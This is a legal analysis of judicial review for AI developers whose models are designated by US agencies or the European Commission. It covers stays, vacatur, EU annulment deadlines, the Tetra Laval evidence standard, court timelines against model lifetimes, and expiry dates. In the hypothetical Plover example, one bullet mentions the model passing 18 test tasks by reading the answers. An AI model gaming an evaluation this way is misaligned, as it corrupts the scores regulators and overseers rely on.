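The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay in April without discussing who was likely to win. The judges accepted that the company would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost sales from the government. But they thought the harm was limited, partly because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and had told employees that Anthropic was now second in the app store. Chief executives have good reasons to reassure customers and staff, but lawyers preparing a request for a stay should check such statements first.

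If the government were restricting sales to the public, the judges' concern about managing wartime procurement would not apply, but a court would have to consider the risk to everyone a dangerous model might harm. A developer could reduce that risk by asking for a partial stay, such as one that bars new customers but lets hospitals and banks already using the model continue. The Commerce Department accepted a similar compromise in June when it let approved organizations use Mythos 5.

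The government suggested that section 1327 doesn't allow a stay, and the court left the question open because it was refusing the stay anyway. If the government is right, a company excluded under section 4713 has no interim protection, however strong its case.

Anthropic had asked for a faster schedule as an alternative, and the court agreed. The company's opening brief was due two weeks later, and the judges heard argument on May 19, 41 days after the order. They took another 129 days to decide.

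### What a winning developer gets

An American court that finds a designation unlawful can set it aside (called vacatur) or send it back to the agency and leave it in force while officials correct their mistakes. Judges choose based on how serious the errors were and how much disruption vacatur would cause. Lin cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit left a faulty decision about a power plant in force because setting it aside could have led to blackouts.

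An agency that made only procedural errors has a good chance of keeping its designation while it corrects them, as in *Hesai*. The D.C. Circuit said that the company's relisting in June weakened the security argument for leaving the old listing in force, but also meant the company would gain less from having it set aside.

A developer in Hesai's position should ask the court to give the agency a deadline. After the D.C. Circuit sent the People's Mojahedin designation back to the State Department in July 2010, the department made no decision for almost two years. In June 2012 the court gave the department four more months and said it would set the designation aside if the department still hadn't decided by then. The department removed the group from its list that September.

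Developers should also consider whether they need an injunction. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that judges should not grant one if setting the agency's decision aside is enough. Setting it aside may not be enough if several agencies are acting on the same finding, or if officials could quickly make the same decision again.

### Suing the European Commission

A developer that wants to challenge its designation by the European Commission must go to the General Court in Luxembourg, the EU's lower court. National courts cannot annul the Commission's decisions. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the developer seek annulment of a decision addressed to it. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

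The developer has two months from notification, and the General Court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the developer is based. In the earlier example, the Commission designated Plover on March 22, 2027. If it notified the company that day, the calculation would be:

March 22 + two months = May 22

May 22 + ten days = June 1, 2027

The deadline moves only if the final day of the period falls on a weekend or an official court holiday. May 22 is a Saturday, but the ten days are part of the same period, so the final day is June 1, a Tuesday. An American 60-day limit running from the same starting date would end on May 21.

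In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company that could clearly have challenged a Commission decision before the deadline, but did not, could not challenge it later in a national court. For similar reasons, a developer that accepts its designation and is later fined for breaking the resulting duties will probably be unable to argue that the Commission should never have designated it.

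#### Which steps a developer can challenge

A developer can challenge only an act that changes its legal position. In *IBM v. Commission* (1981), IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul a statement of objections that the Commission had sent it in a competition case. The Court refused because the statement was only a preparatory step toward a later decision. An alert from the AI Act's scientific panel or a letter proposing a designation should count as preparatory too. The developer can still complain about errors in those documents when it challenges the final decision.

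A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold may have no decision to challenge, since the European Commission has no deadline for answering the developer's arguments. If the Commission does not respond, the developer can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. If the Commission still has not taken a clear position after two months, the developer has another two months to sue for failure to act. A rejection would end that case, but it would give the developer a decision to challenge under Article 263.

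Refusals to reassess a designation are harder to classify because EU courts do not review a decision that merely confirms an earlier one. If the developer sends nothing new, the Commission can argue that its refusal only confirms the designation and that the deadline to sue has passed. A developer should therefore state clearly which facts have changed since the designation.

#### Tetra Laval and complex evidence

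EU judges decide questions of law and procedure for themselves. They review the Commission's complex technical or economic assessments only for manifest error and do not substitute their own view, though the Court of Justice made this standard stricter in *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005).

Tetra Laval, the maker of Tetra Pak cartons, had bought Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2001. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push drinks companies into buying Sidel's machines. The General Court found that the Commission had not proved this and annulled the prohibition, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment.

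The Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything needed to assess the situation, and can support the conclusion. It expected particular care with predictions, because the Commission must consider several possible chains of cause and effect and show which is most likely.

Plover's developer could use each of these requirements:

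- **Accurate:** the score of 60 out of 100 included 18 tasks that Plover passed by reading the answers.
- **Reliable:** another tester could not reproduce the score after correcting the setup.
- **Consistent:** the Commission removed the faulty tasks from Plover's score but left them in the other model's.
- **Complete:** the Commission ignored Plover's modest number of business users.

The Commission would still have discretion. If it corrected the test and found a gap of 17.5 percentage points, it might decide that the models were equivalent because Plover was better at using tools on its own. A judge would ask whether the evidence could support that conclusion, even if another official might have disagreed.

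Article 101 of the AI Act gives EU judges unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of what is appropriate. A developer that challenges its fine therefore risks a higher one. The power to change a fine does not let the judges redo the assessment behind a designation.

#### Suspension and secret evidence in Luxembourg

Under Article 278 of the Treaty, an action does not suspend the contested decision, but the court can order a suspension. Article 279 allows other interim measures. The president of the General Court normally decides such requests. The developer must show both a plausible case and urgency, and the request fails if either is missing. The president also weighs the interests on both sides.

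Financial losses count for less here than in the United States. A company can claim damages from the Commission, so judges generally treat lost sales as reparable unless they would threaten the company's survival or permanently damage its market position. A large developer would find either hard to prove.

The right to damages is often worth little. After UPS won its case over the TNT takeover, it claimed about €1.7 billion from the Commission. The EU courts rejected the claim because UPS had not proved that the Commission's errors caused its losses.

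Article 105 of the General Court's rules covers evidence that affects the security of the EU or its member states. The Commission can show such evidence to the judges alone, who decide whether it is relevant and whether it needs to stay secret. The judges can require a summary for the developer. If they think the secret evidence is essential, they may rely on it as far as strictly necessary, but they must take into account that the developer could not answer it. The Charter still applies, so the developer should at least learn the essence of the grounds for the designation, as in *Kadi II*.

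If the General Court annuls a designation, the decision is normally void from the start. The EU courts can keep an annulled measure in force temporarily, but they tend to set a time limit. In its first *Kadi* judgment (2008), the Court of Justice gave officials up to three months to correct the procedure, and they listed Kadi again within that time. A time limit like this is fairer to a developer than an open-ended American remand, though the result may be the same.

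### Court time and model lifetimes

Frontier models become outdated quickly. Four months after the broad release of GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra in between. Suppose a designated model's potential sales fall by half every four months. After *t* months, the share of its lifetime sales still to come is:

0.5^(t/4)

The table applies this assumption to the length of real cases, counted from the date the company sued. For the ordinary General Court case, it uses 18 months, roughly the average in recent years.

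| Ruling | Time after the suit | Sales still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's preliminary injunction | Under 3 weeks | About 90% |
| The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay to Anthropic | 1 month | 84% |
| Lin's final ruling | 5.6 months | 38% |
| The D.C. Circuit's final ruling on Anthropic | 6.6 months | 32% |
| The General Court's expedited ruling in *Tetra Laval* | 9 months | 21% |
| An ordinary General Court case | 18 months | 4% |
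| The D.C. Circuit's ruling on DJI | 22 months | 2% |
| The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Hesai | 27 months | 1% |

Appeals add to these times. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both Anthropic rulings could face years of appeals. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's decision naming TikTok's owner a "gatekeeper" platform, but it ruled against the company in eight months.

#### Whether a late victory is worth having

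On these figures, a ruling after 18 months is almost useless for the model itself. The developer may never recover the lost sales, and its customers will have moved to a competitor. Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees the right to an effective remedy, but that right means little if the remedy comes after the product is obsolete.

A ruling may still help the developer. It can settle how an agency must test the next model, and it can remove a label that follows the company from one product to another. A ruling also matters more in the EU, where the Commission treats later versions built from the same training run as one model. In the US, withdrawing an old model may not end the lawsuit. Judges can decide an expired dispute if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could rule, an exception that the D.C. Circuit cited in DJI's case. These benefits go mostly to large companies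 that expect to release more models, since a small developer with one product may have closed before the ruling.

#### Making review faster

A developer can ask either court to expedite its case. In Luxembourg it must ask when it files, and normally has to keep its application short. The General Court decided *Tetra Laval* in nine months despite difficult evidence, but the appeal took more than two further years.

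Congress could require the D.C. Circuit to decide within 60 days of argument. Judges would then have less time for technical evidence and may be more inclined to trust the agency. A safer requirement would be an early ruling on interim relief that addresses the merits, even provisionally. Anthropic waited a month for the April order and learned nothing from it about the strength of its case. If the judges had said that the notice looked defective, the department might have corrected it before the summer.

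Deadlines for the agency are easier to justify, since officials already know why they made the decision. Four weeks should be enough to answer a developer's objections when the dispute is about an existing test. Officials have a stronger case for more time when they need to build new tasks or recruit volunteers, as in the Curlew example. A law could allow the extra time if they give a date and explain what work remains. If they miss that date, a court could set a final deadline after which the designation lapses, as the D.C. Circuit did for the People's Mojahedin.

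#### Expiry dates

An expiry date protects a developer without requiring it to sue. If a designation ends after six months unless the agency renews it with fresh evidence, officials have to check whether the model is still unusual. This makes sense when a designation depends on how a model compares with others, because rivals often catch up. It makes less sense when the danger is absolute, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safe when a newer model can do it too.

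Regulators can object that renewals would take up too much time from the few people who know how to test frontier models. With ten designated models and a six-month limit, an agency would have to complete 20 reviews a year. If each took five people a month, the reviews would need more than eight full-time staff. The agency could save effort by repeating only the part of the test that determined the outcome, but developers would still have a reason to delay cooperating in the hope that the deadline would pass. The law could extend the deadline by the length of any delay the developer causes.

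Short expiry dates can also get in the way of judicial review. Anthropic's expedited case in Washington took 200 days, so a six-month order would have expired about two weeks before the ruling. The agency could then renew the order for slightly different reasons and argue that the first case was moot. A legislature that adds an expiry date should state that a renewed designation automatically joins the existing case, so the developer does not have to start again every six months.
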